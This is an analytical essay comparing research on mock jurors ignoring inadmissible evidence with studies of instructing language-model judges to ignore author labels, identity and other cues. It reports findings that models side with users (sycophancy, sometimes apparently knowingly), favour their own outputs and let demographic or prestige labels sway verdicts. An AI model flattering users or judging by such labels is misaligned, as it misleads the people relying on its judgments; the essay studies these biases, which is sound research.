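Several researchers treated a non-significant difference as proof that an instruction had no effect. A meta-analysis is most useful against statistical mistakes like this one, because pooling studies makes small effects easier to detect.

Sklansky's last objection is that journals prefer positive findings, which in this field usually means findings that the inadmissible evidence still biased jurors. Many of the researchers also expected instructions to fail. Steblay and colleagues calculated how many unpublished studies with null results it would take to make their findings non-significant, and the numbers were large. The remaining bias is therefore probably real, but the calculation does not show how much selective publication has exaggerated it.

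Mock-jury experiments may make instructions look more effective than they are. The mock juries in Hastie and colleagues (1983) appeared to obey, but the researchers warned that people may behave unusually well while social scientists are watching. Still, Sklansky's conclusion that instructions work imperfectly fits the evidence better than the claim that they are useless. If instructions were useless, the large reductions in bias in the wiretap experiments, including the one by Engel and colleagues, would be hard to explain.

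However, a change in verdicts does not always mean better judgment. New Jersey's courts wrote a detailed bias warning for jurors about the weaknesses of eyewitness testimony. In an experiment, jurors who heard it relied much less on weak identifications than jurors who heard a more basic version. But the detailed warning made jurors more skeptical overall without improving their resolution, meaning their ability to tell strong identifications from weak ones.

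### Whether judges do better

In a trial without a jury, the judge who excludes evidence often also decides the case. Courts presume that training and experience enable judges to disregard what they have excluded. Wistrich and colleagues tested this presumption with seven hypothetical cases and 265 sitting judges recruited at judicial education conferences.

The judges had difficulty disregarding five kinds of information:

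- a demand that one side had made in settlement talks
- a conversation between a lawyer and a client, which the law keeps confidential
- the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped
- the previous criminal convictions of a person bringing a lawsuit
- information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing

This information influenced their decisions even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

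Judges did much better in two situations. They could ignore a statement that police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer, and they could ignore what a search had turned up when deciding whether police had good enough grounds for it. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (bauersteven, 2011) reports that 20.7% of judges who knew of a suppressed statement convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who did not. The difference is not significant, but a small effect could easily go undetected with this number of judges.

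Both successes involve constitutional rights that judges enforce regularly. By contrast, the students in Kassin and Sommers's experiment gave considerable weight to a wiretap they knew the police had obtained illegally. Judges may set such evidence aside because they accept the reason for excluding it, or because they have practice doing so, but the cases differ in too many other ways to tell which explanation is right.

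The experiment also had no group of laypeople, so it cannot show whether judges outperform jurors. An earlier study by Landsman and Rakos (1994) made that comparison in a civil case. Inadmissible evidence that the defendant had taken safety measures after the accident influenced judges about as much as adults eligible for jury service, although in that study another judge had ruled the evidence inadmissible.

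### A package of four remedies

Sandberg and colleagues tried to strengthen the usual instruction with four additions. Their volunteers read about a man who shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defense. The inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. At the start, jurors committed to disregarding anything inadmissible and gave advice to help future jurors do the same. After the evidence came out, the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones, and the defense lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised this one because its case was weak.

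In Study 1, all 322 participants received the judge's usual instruction, together with one of the 16 possible combinations of the additions, including none. No single addition had a significant effect. Of the 15 effects the researchers tested, only the interaction of all four additions was significant (p = 0.03). They concluded that the additions work together, but they did not correct for the number of tests. If none of 15 independent effects is real, the chance that at least one will look significant is 54%.

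The interaction is also the wrong measure of whether the package works. The researchers used effect coding, which normally scores each addition as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and multiplies the scores to get the interaction. The product is +1 both for people who got all four additions and for people who got none, so it cannot distinguish between them. The paper reports acquittal rates of 60% with the full package and 48% with no additions, but the 48% appears to be the average across all 16 groups. The published coefficients imply a rate of about 54% with no additions, which would leave a gap of 5 or 6 points between groups of about 20 people each.

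Study 2 had 624 participants in four groups:

| Group | Conviction rate |
|---|---|
| No inadmissible evidence | 43.5% |
| Inadmissible evidence, no objection | 44.7% |
| Inadmissible evidence, usual instruction | 46.5% |
| Inadmissible evidence, usual instruction and all four additions | 37.2% |

The old conviction had no significant effect on verdicts (p = 0.82), so there was no detectable bias to correct. Engel and colleagues had the same problem with criminal records. An overall test found no significant differences among the four groups (p = 0.371). The package did better than the usual instruction by 9.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 20. This difference was significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction (p = 0.049), but not on an ordinary two-tailed test (p = 0.098). The researchers had registered their hypothesis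 in advance, which makes a one-tailed test easier to defend, but the evidence is still weak.

Jurors who got only the usual instruction convicted at 1.25 times the rate of the comparison group. Sandberg and colleagues write that these jurors were 1.47 times more likely to convict, but 1.47 is the odds ratio.

Even if the difference is real, the package may not have helped jurors disregard the old conviction. Jurors who received the package convicted less often than jurors who had never heard of the old conviction. The defense lawyer's remark that the prosecution has a weak case is an argument for acquittal, and it might lower convictions even in a trial without inadmissible evidence. Testing that would require condition C, which the experiment lacks.

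The researchers also acknowledge that participants spent about eight minutes on Study 2 and did not deliberate, and that the survey did not check whether they were paying attention. One participant reported having a reasonable doubt but thought the defendant was guilty because the victim had been killed. The researchers concede that the usual instruction may have made no difference because the old conviction had only a weak effect. They still count that result as further evidence that such instructions fail, but it isn't evidence of failure if there was no bias to remove.

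### How often instructions backfire

Five of the 33 studies on Sklansky's list report something like a backfire, in which an instruction, ruling or objection gave the evidence more influence. These are the experiments by Broeder and by Wolf and Montgomery, and later ones by Reinard and Reynolds (1978), Tanford and Cox (1987) and Clark (1994). Wistrich and colleagues cite seven such studies. The two lists share four studies and differ on which of two papers by Tanford and Cox contains the backfire. Wilson and colleagues cite Sue and colleagues' experiment as an example of backfire, but Wistrich and colleagues cite it as one without backfire. Backfire is therefore a minority result, though we can't tell from a count of published studies how often it would happen in court.

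In several of these experiments, the evidence had little influence until somebody drew attention to it. Reinard and Reynolds found that sensational testimony biased jurors only if a lawyer objected or the judge ruled it inadmissible. Wolf and Montgomery's jurors ignored the officer's testimony unless the judge admonished them, and the mention of insurance in Broeder's trial added only $4,000 to the average award when nobody objected. But the wiretaps in the experiments by Kassin and Sommers and by Engel and colleagues raised the conviction rate by 55 and 38 percentage points, and every instruction tested in those experiments reduced that effect. The pattern rests on a handful of studies and may be partly due to chance, since random variation can easily outweigh a small original bias.

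Emphasizing an instruction does not, by itself, seem to make it backfire. Demaine (2008) found that jurors followed an elaborate instruction to disregard police testimony but did not follow a minimal one. An objection may also backfire if the judge overrules it. Steblay and colleagues found that evidence had more impact when a lawyer contested it and the judge then admitted it. In Wilson and colleagues' murder trial, convictions rose from 42% to 51% with an overruled objection. In a second experiment with a different case, they rose from 55% to 63%. Neither increase was significant.

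Some jurors overcorrect instead. Sommers and Kassin (2001) found this mainly among people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard. In one paper, Tanford and Cox found both outcomes when they tested an instruction limiting the use of a defendant's past conviction for perjury. Jurors who received the instruction blamed the defendant more than jurors who heard about the perjury without the instruction. But when a witness also vouched for the defendant's honesty, instructed jurors found against the defendant far less often than jurors who had never heard about the perjury.

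## Why people fail to disregard, and which reasons could apply to a model

Mock jurors usually only partly follow instructions to disregard evidence. Psychologists have several explanations for this, which suggest different remedies. If trying to suppress a thought strengthens it, a judge should say as little as possible about the evidence, but if jurors use the evidence because they think it is good, the judge should explain why they must not. People who write prompts for model judges face the same choice, but the causes that operate in people may not operate in a language model.

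### Trying not to think about it

Sklansky recounts Leo Tolstoy's memory of failing at a game his older brother invented, in which the player had to stand in a corner and not think of a white bear. In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to speak their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever it came to mind. The participants kept ringing the bell. When they were then told to think about the bear, they did so more often than people who had been free to think about it from the start.

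Wegner's explanation, ironic process theory, involves two mental processes. One is an effortful search for something else to think about. The other automatically checks whether the forbidden thought has returned, which requires keeping that thought accessible. Mental load, such as time pressure or a number to remember, weakens the search but not the checking, so the thought comes back more strongly. In a word-association task, Wegner and Erber (1992) found that people under time pressure said a word they were trying to suppress more often than people who were trying to concentrate on it.

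Jurors must follow complicated evidence and long instructions at once, which puts them under a heavy mental load. Sandberg and colleagues cite a juror study that used a Stroop task, in which people name the color of printed words and slow down when a word's meaning is already on their minds. Jurors under greater load responded more strongly to words related to the inadmissible evidence.

But a juror's task differs from Tolstoy's game, because a juror can think about a wiretap all afternoon and still give it no weight in the verdict. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the judge's reasons matter. Jurors in Kassin and Sommers's experiment set aside a recording that the judge called inaudible, but not one that police had made without a warrant. Both groups had to suppress the same phone call, so if the difficulty of suppression were the whole explanation, both should have failed equally.

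### Resisting the order

Jack Brehm's theory of reactance (1966) holds that people who believe they are free to do something are motivated to restore that freedom when it is threatened, and that the forbidden option becomes more attractive to them. In an early experiment, students rated several music records and expected to choose one to keep. When one became unavailable, they rated it more highly than before.

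The theory predicts that a forceful order to disregard evidence at trial will work less well than a mild one, because it is a greater threat to jurors' freedom to decide the case. Wolf and Montgomery's experiment fits this prediction, since the strong admonition left jurors more eager to use the testimony. In Demaine's experiment, jurors obeyed an elaborate instruction but not a minimal one, which does not fit the prediction unless the elaboration made the order feel more reasonable.

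### A story that already includes the evidence

According to the story model of Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors build a story about what happened and choose the verdict that matches it best, rather than adding up items of evidence one by one. In their best-known experiment (1988), all the mock jurors received the same evidence from a murder trial, but in different orders. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defense's evidence came witness by witness, 78% convicted. When the researchers reversed this arrangement, 31% did.

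Sklansky explains that jurors fit their story to the evidence and also interpret new evidence to fit the story. Suppose jurors hear a recorded confession and then an alibi from the defendant's sister. The confession makes her sound like a liar. If the judge later excludes the recording, a juror may conscientiously disregard it and still disbelieve the sister, without noticing that the disbelief came from the recording. This account predicts that evidence will be harder to disregard when it arrives early and changes the meaning of what follows.

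Pennington and Hastie varied the order of the evidence in their experiment and never asked anyone to ignore any of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that jurors cannot disregard what they have heard, although scholars often interpret it that way. People can also revise a story when they learn that part of it was wrong, as the jurors who heard about the inaudible recording may have done.

### Using it on purpose

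Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Intentionally Biased* that people can often ignore information but do not want to. They began with a classic experiment on hindsight bias, in which people who learn the correct answer to a multiple-choice question overestimate how many others would have chosen it. Psychologists had treated this as a failure to set the answer aside. But about 70% of Dietvorst and Simonsohn's participants said that using the answer would make their estimates more accurate, so many of them were probably not trying to ignore it.

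Their third study tested this more directly. Participants had to predict how another person would answer a question, and first said whether they would use the correct answer if they were given it. The researchers then revealed the answer to a random half. Only people who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias. Because the researchers chose at random who saw the answer, the comparison within each group is a randomized experiment. But participants' own responses determined which group they were in, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read instructions.

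The fourth study, with 571 participants, repeated Kassin and Sommers's wiretap experiment and found the same pattern. Jurors' wish to use the recording statistically accounted for the difference between the two reasons for excluding it. Guilty votes fell when the judge explained what would happen if courts allowed searches without warrants. Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* reports that more detailed explanations worked better.

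This theory explains the effect of the judge's reasons more easily than rival theories do. It also explains why jurors find it hard to set aside informative evidence such as a genuine confession. However, in the wiretap experiment by Engel and colleagues, explaining the constitutional violation worked no better than a plain admonition. Asking jurors to make an effort to neutralize the evidence worked somewhat better, which suggests that some jurors were willing to disregard the wiretap but did not try hard enough without that request.

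### Correcting by the wrong amount

Jurors who are willing to disregard evidence still have to work out what their verdict would have been without it. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) use the term mental contamination for an unwanted influence on judgment that a person cannot observe or control. To remove it, a person must notice the influence, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over the judgment to adjust it. Failing at any of these steps leaves a bias, and failing at either of the last two can create a new one.

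In *The Flexible Correction Model*, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty focus on how people estimate direction and size. People cannot see the influence itself, so they rely on their own theories of how such things affect judgment, and adjust in the opposite direction. What remains is then:

remaining influence = actual influence − estimated influence

Suppose a person is judging the ibuprofen answers, and the pharmacist label has the effects shown here, in percentage points:

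| Actual influence | Estimated influence | Remaining influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | +20 | No correction |
| +20 | +5 | +15 | Undercorrection |
| +20 | +30 | −10 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | +10 | −10 | A new bias |

A correction that is right on average can still be wrong in individual cases. If a label adds 40 points in close comparisons and nothing in easy ones, subtracting 20 points everywhere removes the average bias but leaves every comparison biased by 20 points.

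Sommers and Kassin (2001), in *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, observed such an overcorrection in jurors. Participants read about a trial in which the judge excluded an incriminating wiretap, either because it was unreliable or because it violated the defendant's rights. Only jurors who enjoyed thinking hard treated the two rulings differently, disregarding the wiretap when it was unreliable but using it when it was illegal. When it was unreliable, these jurors also rated guilt as less likely than jurors who had never heard of a wiretap. Thinking hard therefore helped them decide which evidence to drop, but not how much to adjust for it. A later experiment with 169 mock jurors, *The Impact of Pretrial Publicity and Need for Cognition on Mock-Jurors' Decisions*, found only a benefit. Among jurors who had seen damaging news coverage, those who enjoyed thinking were less likely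 to vote guilty after deliberating.

Correction theories can accommodate almost any result, because a wrong estimate of the bias can be too high or too low. That makes them hard to refute, but it fits the evidence on warnings. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in the blog post *Overcoming Bias*, report that studies of forewarning found "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects". Researchers could make a firm prediction only if they first measured what people believe about the bias.

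### What a model would need for each explanation

Unlike a juror, who hears a remark once and may half forget it, a model judge has the cue in its input the whole time it works on the verdict. An instruction to ignore the cue does not delete it. Most current models use attention, a mechanism that lets each position in the text draw information from earlier positions. The word "pharmacist" can therefore alter the model's internal representation of the answer that follows it, before the model produces a verdict.

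Each explanation would require something different of a model and predicts a different result:

| Explanation | What the model would need | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic processes | A check for the cue that also strengthens it | Naming the cue increases its effect, especially in long or difficult prompts |
| Reactance | A tendency to resist restrictions | Strict wording works worse than mild wording |
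| Story model | Later text takes on a different meaning because of the cue | A cue shown before the answers is harder to ignore than one shown after them |
| Deliberate use | Treating the cue as evidence of quality | Explaining that the cue is uninformative works better than forbidding its use |
| Faulty correction | An adjustment that does not match the cue's real effect | Some verdicts stay biased while others swing the opposite way |

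A model judge could plausibly make deliberate use of information it was told to ignore, even without anything like a human motive. In the text that models learn from, answers by experts and answers with references are probably better on average. A judge that favors such answers may be applying a sound generalization when its user wants it set aside.

A model's behavior alone doesn't show why it fails to disregard information, because models resemble people in some cases and not in others. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) finds that models playing jurors have "sticky early impressions", as human jurors do. The story model would predict this, but a model could also stick to an early verdict because its own earlier answer remains in the prompt. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o decided a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had previously given to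 31 U.S. federal judges. A legally irrelevant, sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the judges, but not GPT-4o or the law students in the earlier experiment. To find out why a model fails, researchers have to vary the proposed cause or look inside the model.

### Forbidden words

Most direct tests of ironic processes in models forbid the model to mention something. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, tasks such as describing an arctic environment. One version of the prompt asked for a white bear, another forbade it, and a third did not mention it. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a concept is present.

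The probes detected the forbidden bear much more strongly than a bear that nobody had mentioned, but less strongly than a bear the model was supposed to include. Two other small models showed the same order when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it. Even when Llama avoided the forbidden concept, its text was slightly closer in meaning to that concept than text written without the prohibition. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that the concept persists, but say they did not find the full ironic effect, which would require a forbidden concept to be stronger than one the model was free to use.

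Persistence alone is not very surprising, since a model has to represent something in order to avoid it. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. The small change in the model's text is better evidence of an effect, though the study doesn't establish that the activity found by the probes caused the change.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested whether prohibiting a word makes a model more likely to use it. The study used 2,500 prompts with one natural answer each, such as "The capital of France is", and compared how likely Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was to give that answer with and without the line "Do not use the word". When the model had at least an 80% chance of giving the word without the prohibition, it still gave it in 44% of attempts with the prohibition. When the original chance was below 20%, it gave the prohibited word in 5% of attempts.

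The prohibition therefore helped a great deal where the pull of the word was strong, lowering the word's probability by an average of about 56 percentage points in the top group. In the bottom group it made almost no difference on average, partly because a probability near zero has little room to fall. But in 62 of the 1,004 prompts in that group, the forbidden word was the model's most likely answer under the prohibition, which had raised the word's probability by an average of 41 points in those cases. Backfires in the jury experiments also tended to occur where the evidence had little influence to begin with, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

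The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, or about one prompt in six overall. In 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 10 points, but not by enough. Most failures therefore look like weak suppression rather than an ironic rebound. Rana also tested the popular explanation that the model fails when it pays more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". This was true of 90% of failures but also of 93% of successes, so it cannot explain the difference.

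Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) of filler, and measured how likely each model was to say the word next. They report that most models showed a rebound right after the prohibition, that it was strongest when the filler was related to the topic, and that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none.

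Their main measure compares the forbidden word's probability with its probability after the longest filler, when the prohibition is still present but far away. A high score may therefore mean only that the model has just read the word. The researchers also had prompts without the prohibition, which would be a better baseline for measuring a rebound. The measure also can't test Wegner's prediction about mental load, because a model's average score after the longest filler is zero by definition.

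*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies a task closer to judging, in which a model that already knows the answer to a question writes the reasoning that leads to it. Telling the model not to reveal the answer made the reasoning depend on the answer more, while giving the model a structure to follow made it depend on the answer less. The paper attributes this to a monitoring process like Wegner's, but only by analogy. The advice to tell a model what to do, and not only what to avoid, could be right even if the analogy is wrong.

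None of these experiments shows that "ignore the author label" backfires, because they measure whether a model mentions or depends on something in the text it writes. A model judge only has to reach the same verdict it would have reached without the label. It could mention the label in its explanation and still give it no weight, or be swayed by the label without mentioning it.

### Irrelevant text that still has an effect

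Other studies measure the influence of irrelevant text directly, though without telling the model to ignore it. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put unrelated sentences before simple questions. Adding "Computers are useful" lowered a model's score for "Berlin" as the capital of Germany, even though the sentence offers no other answer.

The researchers then looked for the cause in five open models. A model's attention is divided among components called heads, and the middle-layer heads that search for an answer gave little attention to the irrelevant sentence. Blocking all middle-layer heads from attending to the sentence at the final step recovered almost none of the lost support for the right answer. Replacing those heads' output with their output when the sentence is absent recovered 41% to 90% of it, so by the final step much of the damage no longer depended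 on attending to the sentence directly. But the same replacement also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a helpful sentence, such as one that names Berlin as the capital.

This is somewhat like the juror who disregards the confession but still distrusts the alibi. The similarity is limited because a sentence about computers doesn't change the meaning of a question about Germany, and the experiment doesn't involve a story. Still, it shows why an instruction that reduces attention to a cue at the time of the verdict may not remove all of the cue's influence.

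Attention does matter in some tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to arithmetic problems and found that a small Qwen model attended much more to them when it got the answer wrong. This is a correlation, and harder problems could cause both the extra attention and the errors. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added a misleading sentence to medical exam questions. When they blocked the model's attention to that sentence, the model gave the right answer again.

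Hong and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity marked the misleading sentence as the one that fitted the patient's case least well, even when the model followed it. An instruction to ignore text may therefore fail even if the model has correctly identified what to ignore. But a sentence that contradicts a medical case is easier to recognize as out of place than a citation at the end of an answer, which usually belongs there.

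### Whether naming a bias primes it

A warning has to mention the bias it warns against. If merely mentioning the bias makes the cue behind it more influential, a detailed warning could do more harm than a vague one.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Eight models each chose the best of ten research papers for a query. The researchers swapped prestige details, such as citation counts and publication venues, between well-known and obscure papers, and counted how often the recommendation changed. They repeated the test with a mild instruction that listed forms of prestige the model should not consider, and with a strict one that told it to ignore all prestige signals and judge only the abstract.

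| Model | Changed, no instruction | Changed, mild instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 28.8% |

The increase is not significant for any one of these models, but it is significant for the three combined (3.9 points, p = 0.02). In the five smaller open models, the mild instruction reduced changes by 5.7 points overall. The strict instruction reduced them in all eight models.

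Priming could explain the increase, but the strict instruction also mentions prestige, more emphatically, and it helped. Reactance is even less likely, because it predicts that the stricter instruction would do more harm. The outcome measure also counts every changed recommendation, in either direction, and the models ran at their default settings, which allow random variation. An instruction that only made the choice less stable would therefore raise the count without making prestige more attractive.

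Priming by a general statement seems weak. *Lost in Translation* (2026) put the sentence "As everyone knows, common stereotypes about social groups are true" before the items of a test for stereotyping. In English, scores rose slightly in all ten models, but a stricter test detected the rise in only four. If openly endorsing stereotypes has so little effect, merely mentioning them in a warning might have even less. But the stereotyping test measured which sentences the models assigned higher probability to, and a judge that has to reach a verdict may respond differently.

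*CogBias* (2026) reports that a debiasing prompt lowered accuracy by 4.4% on the family of tasks involving judgment biases. It also describes a useful control for studies of a model's internals. If only one of two prompts contains an instruction, any internal difference may reflect the presence of an instruction rather than the bias. *CogBias* therefore includes guidance in both prompts, telling the model either to trust a mental shortcut or to question it. To isolate priming, researchers could similarly compare a warning about the cue with an equally long warning about something unrelated.

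### Corrections that miss

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) provides the best direct evidence about correction. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The descriptions varied the person's race and gender, and a blind version left both out. Because the researchers could also get each model's decision on the blind version, they could see exactly what a perfect correction would have produced.

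They measured the average distance from the blind answer in log odds, where one point multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind ones. This can happen because the instructions also changed how readily the models said yes. The distance between an answer given with an instruction and a blind answer given without one includes this general shift as well as any remaining bias. The larger distances show that the models could not reproduce their own blind decisions, but not that race and gender had more influence than before.

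In some individual cases, the instruction reversed the bias. Without an instruction, GPT-4.1 favored men for a scholarship in all four racial groups. When it was told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favored women in all four. An average over many scenarios would hide such a reversal, because the reversed bias can cancel out bias that remains in other scenarios.

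Christian and Mazor found a clearer overcorrection when they tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The models read both sides of 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning, and chose who was right. Labeling one side as the user's shifted GPT-4.1 toward that side by 9.34 points on the same scale. When instructed not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favor, it favored the other person by 5.94 points, which means the instruction removed 164% of the bias. Two milder instructions, to ignore which side was the user's or to answer as if it didn't know, left between 2.5 and 6.6 points of bias toward the user. Qwen's bias toward the user was originally 16.10 points and stayed above 11 with all three instructions.

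The same instruction corrected too little in one model and too much in another, which is the pattern correction theories describe. GPT-4.1 may have estimated its bias and subtracted the wrong amount, but it may instead have treated the instruction as a hint that the user was in the wrong, which would produce the same numbers without any estimate.

The experiment also tested whether models use such information deliberately. The researchers showed each model the verdict that a copy of it had supposedly reached without knowing which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted that verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". But the label was still in the prompt, and a model that combined the label's influence with the blind verdict would also reject unfavorable verdicts more often. A test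 closer to Dietvorst and Simonsohn's would vary whether the judge has reason to use the cue, for example by telling it in one condition that the author labels are accurate and in another that someone assigned them by coin toss. If the labels swayed the judge equally in both conditions, their influence would not depend on how informative the judge had reason to think they were.

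## Telling model judges to ignore identity and source

Telling a judge to ignore who wrote a text can help only if the judge would otherwise use that information. Many judges do, though this depends heavily on which label they are given.

### How far labels move verdicts

Marioriyad and colleagues tested six kinds of label: the source of a text, its date, and its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and the researchers compared how often it chose the first text. Suppose a judge picks the first story 60% of the time when the label calls its author educated, and 40% of the time when the label calls the author uneducated. The shift is then 20 points. On the creative texts, three of the judges had these shifts:

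| Preference | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 over 1950 | 16 | 71 | 14 |
| Human over language model | 16 | 25 | 11 |
| Educated over uneducated author | 8 | 65 | 46 |
| Older over younger author | 8 | 29 | 15 |
| Male over female author | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Black over white author | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Date and education had the largest effects. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B showed the strongest preference, favoring "educated" authors by 74 points. Source labels usually mattered less, though on the factual questions GPT-4o favored an "expert" answer over one of unknown origin by 18 points, compared with 7 points for a "human" answer. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) had reported the same ranking of sources from a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

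Gender and ethnicity labels had small effects with no consistent direction. Perhaps judges use the labels that would be informative if true. A factual answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date than one from 2025, so preferring the newer one is not obviously a mistake. But that hardly justifies a 71-point preference for newer stories. Alternatively, developers may train their models not to favor people by race or gender and pay less attention to age or schooling. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

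A shift near zero also doesn't prove that a label had no influence. The paper defines its measure as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but its tables report the net difference. If swapping ethnicity labels moved 10 verdicts toward the Black author and 10 toward the white author, the net shift would be zero even though 20 verdicts had changed. And with 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could easily be due to chance.

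Judges' explanations don't help identify what influenced their verdicts. Judges mentioned source labels in at most 2% of explanations and never mentioned the author's age on the creative texts. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B were exceptions, often mentioning education on the factual questions (in 58% and 76% of explanations). On the same questions, Qwen3-235B also mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although the net shift for ethnicity was only 3 points.

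Marioriyad and colleagues did not test an instruction to ignore identity or source. Their prompt asked for the better response overall, "considering correctness and clarity", and gave no guidance about the labels. Their results therefore measure only the bias without such an instruction.

### Labels on a judge's own work

Model judges also tend to rate their own answers too highly, which researchers call self-preference. An instruction to ignore authorship should help if the judge is reacting to a label that names the author, but not if it scores answers higher because they resemble what it would write.

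*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates the effect of labels from that of writing style. Ten models scored sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared pool, so the judges had no writing style to recognize. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. When the researchers matched the sets for quality and added labels, judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own and lower scores to sets labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually picked them.

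With ordinary text, the label seems to matter much less. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked answers to medical questions without being shown which model wrote each one. Every judge still ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing the models' names reduced this bias by about 8%. Most of the bias therefore came from the answers themselves, and an instruction to ignore names would have had little bias to remove. The results may also differ from the first experiment's because "self" is unambiguous, whereas a model that reads its own product name has to recognize that the name refers to it.

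Self-preference also depends on the task. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), self-preference is clearest when models score or compare free-form text. It was weak or absent when four models revised text to meet requirements that a program could check.

Few studies directly test an instruction to ignore authorship. The closest test is by Christian and Mazor, who told GPT-4.1 to ignore which side of a dispute was the user's. The instruction only partly removed the model's bias. Most of the evidence on instructions about identity comes from related tasks in which a model makes decisions about people.

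### Yes-or-no decisions about people

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used a language model to help write 70 scenarios about decisions such as whether to approve a mortgage, offer a job or grant parole. In each scenario, "yes" was the good outcome for the person. They varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts, and recorded how likely Anthropic's Claude 2.0 was to answer "yes".

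Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 had higher log odds of saying yes to women, non-binary people and people who were not white than to a 60-year-old white man, and lower log odds of saying yes to people over 60.

The researchers tried about ten additions to the prompt, including these:

| Type of line | What it told the model |
|---|---|
| Plain request | It is "really important to me" that demographic characteristics do not influence the decision (other versions repeat "really" two or four times) |
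| Legal warning | The same, plus a ban on discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups, with a warning of legal consequences |
| Disregard instruction | A technical quirk forced us to include the full profile, so decide as you would if someone had removed the protected characteristics |
| General appeal | Give an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes |
| Bias warning | Your biases tend to favor groups that have faced discrimination, so think aloud about how to avoid this |

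Several of these brought the differences close to zero. The legal warning and the disregard instruction did especially well, with an average difference of about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%.

An instruction could also produce equal results by making the model answer "yes" to everyone. To check for this, Tamkin and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after adding each instruction. For the two best instructions, the correlation was about 0.92, so the model still distinguished between strong and weak cases in much the same way.

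This check would miss an instruction that halved everyone's odds of a "yes", because the correlation would stay perfect. The original answers are also a poor standard, because they contain the bias that the instruction is supposed to remove. A better standard is the model's answer when the prompt omits the person's demographics, but the experiment did not include that version. Christian and Mazor's later experiment did, and a similar instruction moved other models' decisions further from the ones they made without demographics.

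Tamkin and colleagues also found that bias increased when the scenario was written in an anxious, emotional style and decreased when it was written as a formal bulleted list. Changing the style affected the discrimination score about as much as changing the instruction did, so an instruction tested on one kind of prompt may not work as well on another.

### Adding realistic detail to a hiring prompt

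Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested that directly. They asked models whether to interview candidates for information technology jobs, using about 110 real resumes and changing only the names and pronouns. In the simple setting, the prompt contained little beyond the resume. The realistic setting added a company description with text from the careers page of a firm such as Meta.

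Every prompt also included one of four anti-bias instructions. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second was close to Tamkin and colleagues' legal warning. The third told the model to look for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements that might exclude protected groups. The fourth was a long statement about fair hiring that warned against favoring candidates of any race.

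The table gives the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favor Black candidates.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and internal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
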